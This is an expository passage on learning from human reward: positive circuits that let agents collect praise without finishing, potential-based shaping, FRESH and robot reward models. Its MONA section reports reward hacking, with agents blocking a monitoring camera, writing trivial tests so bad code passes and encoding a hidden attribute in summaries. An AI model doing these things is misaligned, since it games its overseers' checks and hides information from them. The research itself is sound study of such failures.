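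Programmers who write their own rewards rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), collected the values from earlier systems with human trainers, partly by emailing the researchers, and found that nearly all were lower than usual, a pattern nobody had remarked on before. Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie's Kitchen 0.75. Pilarski and colleagues used 0.99, but their system took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for 0.134 of its value. For a robot that moves every 0.8 seconds, this discounting is equivalent to a γ of about 0.2.

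### Trainers are generous

The values are probably low because people give more praise than criticism. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen experiments, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of the session, when the robot usually performed worst. Over the whole session, 69.8% of signals were positive.

Knox and Stone then checked the reinforcement given by 27 people who had trained Tetris agents and 19 who had trained Mountain Car agents. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reinforcement in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative reinforcement.

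TAMER copes well with this, but an agent that adds up reinforcement may not.

### Positive circuits

Suppose the trainer of the six-square robot presses "good" for every move towards the dock and nothing for a move away. The robot can go from square 6 back to 5, which earns 0, and then from 5 to 6 again, which earns 1. It can repeat this forever, at an average of 0.5 per step. A repeatable loop with a total above zero is a *positive circuit*. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.5 per step is worth about

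0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 × 100 = 50

Docking ends the run, so the robot receives praise for it only once. Unless the trainer gives docking a reinforcement of about 50, the robot gets a higher total by never docking.

The exact worth of shuttling between the two squares, starting from square 6, is γ/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Worth of shuttling forever |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 |
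| 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 |
| 1 | Unlimited |

If a trainer presses "good" once for docking, docking is worth 1, which is less than the shuttle is worth at any γ above 0.62. Five quick presses would make docking worth more than the shuttle at γ = 0.9 but would be far too few at 0.99. At γ = 1, no finite number of presses is enough.

The trainer could break this loop by pressing "bad" for every move away from the dock, which would bring the loop's total down to 0. But the trainer would also have to make sure that none of the many other loops had a positive total, and Knox and Stone suspected that people would find this very unnatural. Researchers had already encountered loops with positive totals in rewards they had programmed themselves, but had not connected them with human trainers.

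### VI-TAMER, step by step

Comparing discount factors fairly requires an agent that gets close to the highest total possible under its current model. Otherwise, a failure might be due to poor planning rather than the choice of γ. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) therefore combines TAMER's model of the trainer with *value iteration*, a standard planning method, in an algorithm called VI-TAMER.

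In their grid experiments, the agent moved every 800 milliseconds and did the following:

1. In state s, pick the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′), where V is the agent's current estimate of the best total from each state.
2. Split the trainer's presses among recent steps and update Ĥ, as the later versions of TAMER do.
3. Every 20 milliseconds, go through all the states and set V(s) to the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′) over the actions.

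All values start at 0. Line 3 runs about 40 times between moves, so a press soon affects the values of distant states. The method needs the transition function T, which the designer supplies. With γ = 0, the V terms become zero and the agent is an ordinary TAMER agent.

An agent like this finds positive circuits quickly. Suppose the trainer gives a reinforcement of 5 for docking and γ is 0.99. From square 6, the robot can dock immediately for 5, or it can step back to square 5, return for another "good" and then dock, which is worth 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.89. Each further detour raises the total, so with more updates the agent learns that the best plan is never to dock.

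### What happened when γ rose

The first experiment reused feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers, who had all trained myopic agents. Knox and Stone took the model of each trainer's feedback and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise its predictions at 15 values of γ. The algorithm ran for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car failed to reach the top of the hill within the limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. For every model, the agent collected more predicted reinforcement per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was succeeding at its objective even though it failed at the task. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models and saw each one circle through roughly the same states. The agents had often driven well early in learning, before they discovered a loop.

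But the trainers had adapted to myopic agents and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones, so in the second experiment people trained VI-TAMER live. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, and each episode ended when the frog reached the water. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1) until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

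Success fell steadily as γ rose. The groups were small, with 42 trainers in total, but significantly more agents reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was also significant, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not.

Of the 42 reinforcement models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. An agent that maximised undiscounted total reinforcement under any of these 35 would never choose to finish. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback still created a positive circuit.

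In each group, the agents that never reached the water had the trainers who gave the highest ratios of praise to criticism. Positive circuits explain this result, which would be strange if reinforcement were an ordinary reward. The highest ratio at which agents still reached the water also fell as γ rose.

Some trainers noticed that something was wrong and changed their feedback. At γ = 0, every trainer gave more praise than criticism, while at 0.99 and above, most gave more criticism than praise. One person who trained an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. So people can adapt somewhat to a far-sighted agent, but in this experiment they often did not adapt enough.

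A designer could remove every positive circuit by making all feedback negative, for example by counting "good" as a small penalty and "bad" as a large one. The agent would then hurry to end the episode. Knox and Stone rejected this method because it works only if every ending is a good one. If the robot could also end the episode by falling down the stairs, it might choose whichever ending was nearer.

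### Making the goal a new beginning

A positive circuit competes with the goal because reaching the goal ends all further praise. The designer can remove this penalty without changing anything for the trainer by making the task *continuing*, so that for the agent, the goal leads straight back to the start.

Suppose the six-square robot returns to square 4 each time it docks, and the trainer gives one "good" for docking. The route from 4 to 5 to 6 to the dock then repeatedly earns 1 on each of its three moves. At γ = 0.99, that is worth 100, while shuttling between 5 and 6 is still worth about 50. The robot now docks after one press instead of 50.

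The trainer's general generosity also stops affecting how the plans rank. An extra 0.5 for every move adds the same 50 to every plan. In the episodic version, it adds 50 to endless shuttling but only 0.5 to docking from square 6.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with a continuing task and 107 trainers. Success rates were similar at every γ below 1, and the share of agents that reached the water five times was highest at 0.99. They describe this as the first time a person successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live feedback alone. More praise was no longer associated with failure, and at γ of 0.9 and below it was associated with success.

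### What the far-sighted agents had learned

If all the agents did about equally well, a designer has no obvious reason to choose a high γ. Knox and Stone looked for a benefit by testing the successful agents in situations their training might not have covered.

First, they started each agent from ten cells off the shortest route. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten within 100 steps. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often. However, some agents may have visited these cells during training, and the amount of experience may have differed between the groups.

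Then Knox and Stone blocked the route two cells before the water, so the agents had to find another way. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 succeeded, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 succeeded.

The length of the route helps explain the difference. A number the trainer gives for the 19th move keeps 83% of its value at the start when γ is 0.99, 15% when it is 0.9 and 0.2% when it is 0.7. At 0.7, praise for reaching the water barely influences the first few moves, so the agent depends on the feedback it gets along the way. The far-sighted agents were more likely to have learned where the water was as well as which moves their trainers liked. But 10 of the 19 still failed, and every agent in the test had already mastered the original route, so the result shows what agents can learn from a good training session rather than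 a typical one.

The test also exposed a weakness of state-action models. The trainers had praised the move into the cell that was now blocked, so a model of the form Ĥ(s, a) would keep predicting praise for it, even though the robot now bumped into the obstacle. Knox and Stone therefore set the predictions for the two affected state-action pairs to 0. They noted that a model that also took the next state as input would have predicted 0 without this correction if it didn't generalise between transitions, because it would have had no feedback on bumping there.

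### When the agent updates only nearby states

VI-TAMER can update every state 40 times per move because there are only 30 states. In a larger task, an agent usually has to concentrate on states it can reach soon. To test the effect of this restriction, Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating 40-step paths from its current state and updates only the states along them.

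With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, aVI-TAMER did much worse than VI-TAMER. The median VI-TAMER agent first reached the water after 70 steps, and the median aVI-TAMER agent after 250. The difference in how many agents reached it ten times was highly significant.

The trainers' generosity again seems to be responsible. All values start at 0 and most feedback is positive, so a state looks better once the agent has updated it. The agent therefore stays in the area it knows and updates the same states again. It rarely gets near the goal, so the trainer has little chance to praise it there. In Knox and Stone's maps of the learned values, distant states are often still at exactly 0, which fits this account.

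Starting the values higher would encourage the agent to explore. But a trainer would then watch it try one disapproved move after another, apparently ignoring the feedback, and training would be much slower. Knox and Stone suggested starting at an estimate of the average feedback instead, but did not test this.

Results were similar in Mountain Car when the researchers reran the old trainer models with a continuing task. Performance was better than in the episodic version at every γ of 0.3 or more, with the largest gain, 153 steps per episode, at 0.99. It was still worse at high discount factors than at low ones. The best average came at 0.7, but its lead of 8.4 steps over γ = 0 could have been due to chance.

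In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water. Falling in counted as failure, so constant criticism no longer taught the right behaviour. VI-TAMER with a continuing task again had the best results. In the episodic version, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER, probably because its weaker planning made it worse at finding the positive circuits that the episodic objective wrongly favours.

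They advised using myopic learning in applications, where an agent can seldom update every state, and studying far-sighted learning with continuing tasks in research. This still seems reasonable when trainers give reinforcement by pressing buttons, although the evidence comes from two small tasks.

### Do people mean their feedback to be added up?

A trainer might carelessly create positive circuits and remove them once the problem became clear. Or people might not think of feedback as something to collect. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested these possibilities with cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path along the left and top edges to a house without entering the garden, which filled the other four tiles. Thirty-nine people each saw 24 single moves, all by different dogs, and responded on a scale from a mild shock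 (−1) through "doing nothing" (0) to a few treats (+1).

One loop runs along most of the path, cuts through the garden and returns to the start. For 36 of the 39 people, the responses to the loop's six moves added up to a positive number, and the average was 1.20. A dog that wanted as many treats as possible would have kept repeating the loop. Only one person's responses looked like those of somebody training such a dog.

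Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), analysed the same responses in more detail. At γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 people created a positive circuit. Yet their responses over all 24 moves were almost balanced, averaging −0.03. So generosity makes positive circuits more common, but an even-handed trainer can also create them by praising each correct move more than they punish the detour back to it.

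The trainers also understood the trade they were offering, since when asked, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use feedback mainly to communicate which actions are correct, and expect the learner to interpret it that way. TAMER uses feedback in a similar way, and this conclusion is the best argument for γ = 0 that does not depend on a particular algorithm. It also fits the idea, which later researchers developed, that feedback expresses an action's advantage.

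People rewarded circuits less when they taught a single dog that gradually improved. When the dog walked round the six-move loop on the last day, 24 of 37 people still gave it a positive total. In a version with a longer run of perfect days, the average total was no longer clearly above 0, though people still praised the correct moves along the path.

### What this means for state signals

The reinforcement models in Knox and Stone's experiments all took a state and an action as input, so we can't infer from the count of 35 in 42 how often a state signal would contain a positive circuit. The basic argument still applies, because it depends only on adding up numbers until the run ends. A state signal may even be more vulnerable to positive circuits.

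On the six squares, the robot can stay where it is by driving into a wall. A state-action model can learn that the trainer dislikes this, but a state model assigns the same value to staying on square 6 as to arriving there. If that value is positive, the robot has a one-step circuit. At γ = 0.99, if square 6 has a value of 0.1, staying there and bumping into the wall forever is worth 10. Every square on this floor touches a wall, so the only safe state signals are those with no positive value except at the dock.

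People do not naturally give such signals. Ho and colleagues found that 17 of their 39 participants judged moves mainly by the kind of tile the dog ended up on. They praised it for stepping onto the path even when it was walking away from the house. Most of them had correctly described the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and "go to the house" later, or expected the dog to recognise the two types of tile. With feedback like this, a dog that seeks the largest total reward can walk back and forth on the path and be praised for every step.

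Making the task continuing would help less with these trainers. If every permitted square earns 1, walking back and forth earns as much as repeatedly going to the goal. Going to the goal would earn more only if the trainer valued the goal more than the squares on the way to it.

Signals about changes of state can avoid positive circuits, which are loops whose total reinforcement is above 0. The 2008 linear model cannot contain one because its predictions around any loop add up to 0. The same is true of state scores used as potentials.

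### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted judges

Researchers have recently returned to myopic learning as a way to make AI systems safer. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly by doing something its designers would not want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, sets γ to 0, and the agent maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how useful each action will be later. TAMER's trainers do much the same as this overseer when they press "good" for a move because of where it leads.

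One test used a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when a block fell in. Each block in the hole earned 1, and each step subtracted 0.01. By pushing one block in front of the camera, the agent could keep the episode going and earn the block reward twice. As in a positive circuit, it gained by delaying the end of the episode. The myopic agent pushed in a single block, as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to obstruct the camera.

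Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent looked and how accurate the overseer's approval was. With accurate approval, the myopic agent did well. As the approval became noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but there was often a middle range of horizons where it succeeded without cheating. A designer with an unreliable trainer might therefore do better with a moderate horizon than with either extreme.

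In two other tests, a language model completed a two-step task. In one, it wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad programs could pass. The myopic version earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. In the other, it had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The ordinary agent learned to encode the nationality in the wording of the summary, but the myopic one did not.

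The overseer must judge whether an action seems sensible without waiting to see how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval for the loan summaries on the decision that a fixed model then made, the agent started hiding the nationality again. Human trainers often wait for results, as the Bowling trainers probably did before pressing a key. That was harmless in Bowling, where the agent cannot fake a fallen pin, but it could be a problem when the agent can influence what the trainer sees.

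Myopic learning does not prevent hacks that take only one step, and it rules out good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. The approval in their tests came from language models and computed functions, so the tests do not show how well people would provide it.

Language models that solve mathematics problems give a closer parallel to the praise-collecting robot. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score each step of a written solution, using a dataset in which people had marked steps as correct or incorrect. When they then trained a language model to maximise the sum of these scores, it learned to produce steps of preliminary thinking, which scored well, without going on to solve the problem, and its training collapsed almost at once. Like the robot, the model collected approval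 without finishing its task, although this is not strictly a circuit, because the state includes all the text so far and never repeats.

Cheng and colleagues kept the step scores but replaced their sum with their minimum, so a solution's value is the score of its worst step. Training stayed stable for longer, and the model reached about the same reasoning performance as one trained on whether its final answers were right, in 30% as many training steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise explains the improvement by noting that the minimum stops a few high-scoring steps from making up for wrong ones, as they can in a sum.

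Judging each route by its lowest-earning move would also get the six-square robot to its dock, because every move on the direct route earns 1, while the shuttle includes a move that earns 0. This would not help if the trainer praised every permitted square, because the lowest-earning move would then earn the same on both routes.

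## What happens when people are asked to judge states themselves?

A designer can ask a trainer whether an action was good or whether the current situation is good, and the answers often differ. When the six-square robot goes right from square 4, the move is good even though square 4 is the worst square on the floor. Driving into the wall on square 6 is useless, but the robot is still in a good place because the dock is one move away.

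Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, asked people to judge both actions and states. They describe an action label as a local judgement that ignores how good the state is, and a state label as a more global judgement of the rewards the agent can still obtain. A state label is therefore closer to a value than to a reward for one step. For example, arriving on square 6 earns a task reward of 0, but the square's value, V, is 10. A person who calls square 6 good is probably judging something closer to the 10.

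Not everyone will judge a state by estimating what comes next. In the dog-training study by Ho and colleagues, many people judged moves by the kind of tile the dog ended up on, which is closer to applying a rule about where the dog is allowed to be.

### Paying for the same dock three times

Suppose a trainer scores the squares perfectly, giving each its value under the best policy with γ = 0.9, so that square 5 gets 9 and square 6 gets 10. The designer pays the robot the score of each square it enters, on top of the task's reward of 10 for docking. The trip from 4 through 5 and 6 to the dock then has a return of

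9 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 26.1

The correct return is 8.1. Docking is the only valuable thing on this floor, but the robot collects its value three times, once on square 5 and once on square 6 for the prospect of docking, and once more for docking.

The same thing happens on any route. If a reward r comes n steps after the first move, it is part of the value of each of the n states the robot enters on the way. After discounting, each of these states adds γⁿ⁻¹r to the return, so a longer route counts the same reward more times.

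The scores also create a positive circuit, because bumping into the wall on square 6 forever is worth 100, while docking from there is worth 10. The designer caused this by using the scores as rewards, although every score was correct as a value.

### Paying for the change in score

The remedy is potential-based shaping, which subtracts what the robot's last position was already worth. The score of a state is its *potential*, Φ(s), and the robot receives

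F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each step. Over N steps, every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the discounted payments add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a loop, the robot ends where it began, so s_N = s₀. At γ = 1 the total is then 0, whatever the scores are.

Suppose a robot drives in a loop through three places, A, B and C, which the trainer has scored 2, 5 and 9.

| Move | Paying the new score | Paying the change, γ = 1 | Paying the change, γ = 0.9 |
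|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 9 | 4 | 3.1 |
| C to A | 2 | −7 | −7.2 |
| One lap | 16 | 0 | −0.54, after discounting |

The small loss at γ = 0.9 does not penalise driving in circles. Every endless plan from A gets −2 in total, which is −Φ(A), whether the robot circles forever or stays at A, so these rewards don't favour one endless plan over another.

The γ in the formula must match the agent's. If the designer gives an agent with γ = 0.9 the plain changes of 3, 4 and −7 as rewards, a lap is worth 3 + 3.6 − 5.67 = 0.93. The total is positive because the loss comes last and is discounted most, so the agent again gains by going around the loop.

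Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into such a loop in 1998 when they taught an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a version with round numbers. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so without discounting, an agent can collect more reward by repeating them enough times than by reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in potential between places along the road, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained. The two steps then total −2, the same as without a bonus.

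### The conditions of the theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these payments leave the best policies unchanged. The proof takes the equation that defines the best action values,

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. After adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, the result is the same equation for the task with the extra payments, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their order stays the same.

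The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Φ depends only on the state and stays fixed while the agent learns.
- The agent receives the payment at every step, in addition to the task's own reward.
- Either γ is below 1, or every policy eventually reaches an end state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual rule that an end state must have a potential of 0, and credits Marek Grześ with showing in 2017 that breaking this rule can change what the agent learns. If the potential isn't 0, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) acts as an extra reward for ending the run in that state. If the robot can end its run either at the dock or at the bottom of the stairs, that extra reward could change which one it chooses.

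The trainer's scores do not have to be accurate. If a trainer gave square 4 the highest score, the robot would go into the corner at first, but the robot's best policy would still be to dock. Accurate scores do make learning faster. If Φ equals V on the six squares, the shaping reward and the task reward add up to 0 for every best move, −0.9 for a bump on square 5 and −1.71 for going left from there, so even a robot that considered only the immediate reward would choose correctly. A rough estimate can also help. For a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

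Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q-values start at the potentials. A person's judgement of a state can therefore serve as a first guess at its value, which the agent corrects from experience.

Requiring a fixed Φ is awkward when a model of the trainer is still learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold if the agent subtracts the score that was current when it left a state and adds the score that is current when it arrives in the next, because the terms still cancel. An agent that learns from stored experience can easily break this pairing. Bahrpeyma points out that updating only one of the two scores in an old example prevents the cancellation, while updating both keeps each reward consistent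 but makes the learning target change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe for every possible transition function, though another form may still be harmless in a particular task. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct bonuses without this guarantee. The theorem also does not show that learning will be faster. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential should make no difference, but Bahrpeyma reports that it measurably affected performance in experiments with neural networks.

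Under the theorem, potential-based rewards preserve the best policy for an existing task reward. The main difficulty for an agent like TAMER is that it has no task reward. If the agent receives only potential-based rewards, and end states have a potential of 0, its total reward from a given start is −Φ(s₀) whatever it does, so a far-sighted agent has no reason to prefer docking. A myopic agent can still use the scores by moving to the highest-scoring neighbour, provided that the trainer scores the dock highest of all. A designer who has only a person's judgements of states should therefore make the agent look just one step ahead. If the designer also has a task reward, the judgements can be used as potentials.

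### Two kinds of label in FRESH

FRESH combines human labels with the reward from an Atari game. The person reviews recordings of the agent's past games, slowed down if necessary, rather than watching it live. For each moment, the person can mark the action as good or bad, mark the state as good or bad, choose "not sure", or skip the rest of the recording. Because each label belongs to a particular moment, the system does not have to work out which moment a delayed press refers to.

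A neural network learns to predict the labels from four consecutive greyscale screens. It has 20 separate output networks, or *heads*, on top of shared lower layers. Ten heads predict whether the state is good. The other ten predict which action is best, assuming that every state has exactly one best action. A "good" label raises the probability of the labelled action, while a "bad" label raises the combined probability of all the others.

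Each head trains on its own random sample of the labels, so their predictions tend to differ in situations that few labels cover. The system measures confidence as 1 minus the standard deviation of these predictions. In the main experiments, it used a state prediction only if the standard deviation was below 0.02, which kept about 85% of predictions. For action predictions, the limit was 1, which kept about 97%. The formula for actions uses the standard deviation of their index numbers, so a split between actions 1 and 4 gives lower confidence than a split between actions 1 and 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

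The system then turns confident predictions into extra reward:

total reward = game reward + 0.2 (if the agent took the predicted best action) + 0.1 (if the next state is predicted to be good)

The reinforcement learning algorithm Double DQN learns from this total.

The state bonus is a fixed reward for each step that ends in a good state. Because it is not potential-based, it can create positive circuits. Xiao and colleagues knew about this danger and added a penalty for steps on which the screen barely changed. This penalizes an agent that stands still but not one that moves around a larger loop. As future work, they suggested converting the network's output into a potential. If good states had a potential of 0.1 and bad ones 0, the agent would gain 0.099 for entering a good state, lose 0.001 for each step it stayed in good states, and lose 0.1 for leaving.

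### What the state labels were worth

Before training the agent, Xiao and colleagues collected 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing on recordings of random play, starting with the highest-scoring recordings. During training, they asked for more labels every 30 games and refitted the network after every 300 new labels.

The labellers gave about one "good" for every five "bad", whereas Knox and Stone found that live trainers give mostly positive feedback. The difference may arise because someone who reviews a recording has no learner to encourage. This is a likelier explanation than the mostly poor play in the recordings, since live trainers also praise agents that play poorly. If it is right, having people label past games might be a simple way to avoid overly positive feedback, but nobody has tested this directly.

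In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points over five runs, compared with 70.5 for Double DQN alone. FRESH's average was 21.4% higher than a human expert's but only slightly higher than Deep TAMER's average of about 180, which was achieved without using the game's reward. In Skiing, FRESH averaged −4,400, the same as the human expert. An agent that took the feedback network's predicted best action did worse in Skiing, so the game's reward helped beyond what the labels provided.

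Xiao and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label in Bowling, reusing the labels they had already collected. The agent still beat the human expert with action labels alone, and did only slightly worse than with both kinds. It never reached a high score with state labels alone. They concluded that state labels are not enough to guide learning in this game.

That conclusion may underestimate state labels. While a ball is rolling towards the pins, every screen probably counts as good. If the roll lasts 30 steps, the agent collects a total bonus of 3 for one throw, although its prospects hardly change after the release. The experiment therefore tested state labels as flat bonuses, which count the same prospects repeatedly. Rewarding changes in the predicted state score would have put most of the bonus at the throw, when the agent has a decision to make. Without that comparison, the result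 shows that FRESH's state bonus is weak in Bowling, but not that people's judgements of states contain too little information.

Another option is to treat each kind of feedback as evidence about a hidden reward function rather than as the reward itself. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. It uses a separate formula for each type to describe how likely a person is to give that feedback under a given reward function. For instance, a demonstrator is more likely to choose actions with a high Q-value, and a supervisor is more likely to stop an agent whose recent actions have fallen far short of the best ones. State labels are not among the four types, but a designer could add them by assuming that people are more likely to call a state good if its value is high. The model would then learn from the label without rewarding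 the agent for it at every step.

### Robot reward models

State scoring is now common in robotics, but a model usually does it rather than a person. A *robot reward model* compares camera images with a task description, such as "put the books back", and returns a score. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues surveyed 114 such methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and grouped them by the question each is used to answer.

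| Family | Methods | Question | Closest idea in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12 | Is the task done, or will it fail? | A reward for success |
| Absolute progress | 29 | How far along is it? | A potential, Φ(s) |
| Relative | 23 | Which is better? | A transition signal, if it compares before and after |
| Temporal value | 26 | Which stage is it at, and how much time or reward is left? | A value, V(s) |
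| Hybrid | 24 | Several of these at once | A mixture |

Most of the methods evaluate camera images, and only a minority also take the robot's action as input. A designer can use a progress score directly as Φ in the shaping formula.

Only some of these models learn from human judgements. RoboReward trains on attempts that people graded from 1 to 5, along with altered demonstrations. For Robo-Dopamine, people mark key frames in videos. ARM uses people's labels of whether a stretch of video shows progress, regression or stagnation, and Freeform Preference Learning uses comparisons people make using a criterion they have put into words. As in FRESH, people label recordings rather than acting as trainers who react to a robot while it learns.

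Many other models need no such labels. Robometer learns from timing, task outcomes and automatically generated comparisons. RynnValue uses a video's timestamps to learn to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. RL-VLM-F replaces the human judge with a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text, and learns from that model's comparisons. GVL and TOPReward query an existing vision-language model without training it for the task. Some methods, such as VIP, train on "human video", which means recordings of people doing things rather than evaluating a robot.

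### Scores that follow the clock

Liang and colleagues also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Nineteen were specialised reward models, and most of the rest were general-purpose vision-language models. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot completed part of the task and when it lost progress, which gave a reference score that could rise or fall. The score changed 17,381 times when sampled once per second, and about one in ten of those changes was a fall.

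The best evaluators were good at judging how an attempt ended. On tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The tenth of all attempts with the highest final scores from Robometer were all fully complete.

Scores during the attempt were much less reliable. The table shows the correlation between each evaluator's scores and elapsed time in successful attempts, and each evaluator's F1 score for detecting falls. F1 combines the share of falls the evaluator detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

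| Evaluator | Source of its labels | Correlation with time | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | None | 1.00 | 0 |
| RoboReward (4B) | People's grades and altered demonstrations | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | Human key frames and automatic examples | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Flora-Rewarder | People, recorded successes and a vision-language model | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | Time, outcomes and automatic comparisons | 0.83 | 0.21 |
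| RynnValue (8B) | Timestamps | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| TOPReward | None for this task | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | None for this task | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A high correlation with time is easy to get, since a clock scores a perfect 1. On attempts where the task went backwards or remained unfinished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators mostly followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. This is partly because time and progress increase together in the successful demonstrations used for training, so a model can fit its labels well by learning how far into the video it is.

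In one attempt to put books back, the robot knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the reference score dropped to zero. Of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted for this video, five lowered their scores, and two others ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell. Misplaced objects were even harder to detect, because the robot's movements look like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. General-purpose models that compared one moment with the next detected at most 35% of the drops in score that followed such a mistake.

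The table shows no clear advantage for human labels, although the models differ in too many other ways to compare cleanly. What the labellers judged seems to matter more. RoboReward's graders judged how an attempt ended, and 93% of the attempts in its top tenth were fully complete, compared with 47% in a random selection. But it had the lowest F1 for falls of all the specialised evaluators. Its five grades are too coarse to reflect most changes, and its output stayed the same in 73% of transitions where the task state had changed.

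None of the 27 evaluators could report that the camera showed too little to judge. FRESH gave its labellers a "not sure" button for this. When no view showed the task, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of images reported progress anyway.

These errors also weaken the argument for using progress scores as potentials. The shaping rewards around a loop cancel only if the robot gets the same score when it returns to the same state. An evaluator that watches the whole video may give the same scene 0.3 after ten seconds and 0.5 after twenty. At γ = 1, a robot that circles back to that scene gains 0.2 without making any progress. The gain is limited because progress cannot go above 1, and setting the potential to 0 at the end of the run cancels it. But the robot still gets misleading rewards while it learns, and if the progress score is its only reward, it has no separate task reward to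 correct them.

Liang and colleagues therefore recommend matching the evaluator to its use. To choose the best of several finished attempts, an evaluator only has to rank them correctly, and the strongest evaluators already do. Shaping is more demanding because the robot searches for whatever raises its score, including behavior that the evaluator scores too highly by mistake. They cite *CriticHack*, a 2026 study in which training a robot with a fixed, learned reward could make it succeed more often but also pick the wrong object more often.

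## Does the signal stay the same while the agent learns?

Fitting Ĥ makes sense only if the same input keeps getting roughly the same feedback. Suppose the six-square robot has been bumping into walls, and the trainer presses "good" when it finally goes right from square 4. A hundred trips later, the robot does this every time, and the trainer has stopped pressing. The state, the action and the resulting square are the same, so none of H(s), H(s, s′) or H(s, a) can account for the change.

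Feedback is *policy-dependent* if it changes with how well the agent currently behaves. Cobot's users gave less feedback over the months, which fits this definition, but they may just have got bored. A stronger test is whether the same move can get praise from one trainer and punishment from another because of what the agent did earlier.

### One step, three histories

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran this test with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants first saw examples of three kinds of dog. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50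 (punishment) and 50 (reward), with "do nothing" at 0.

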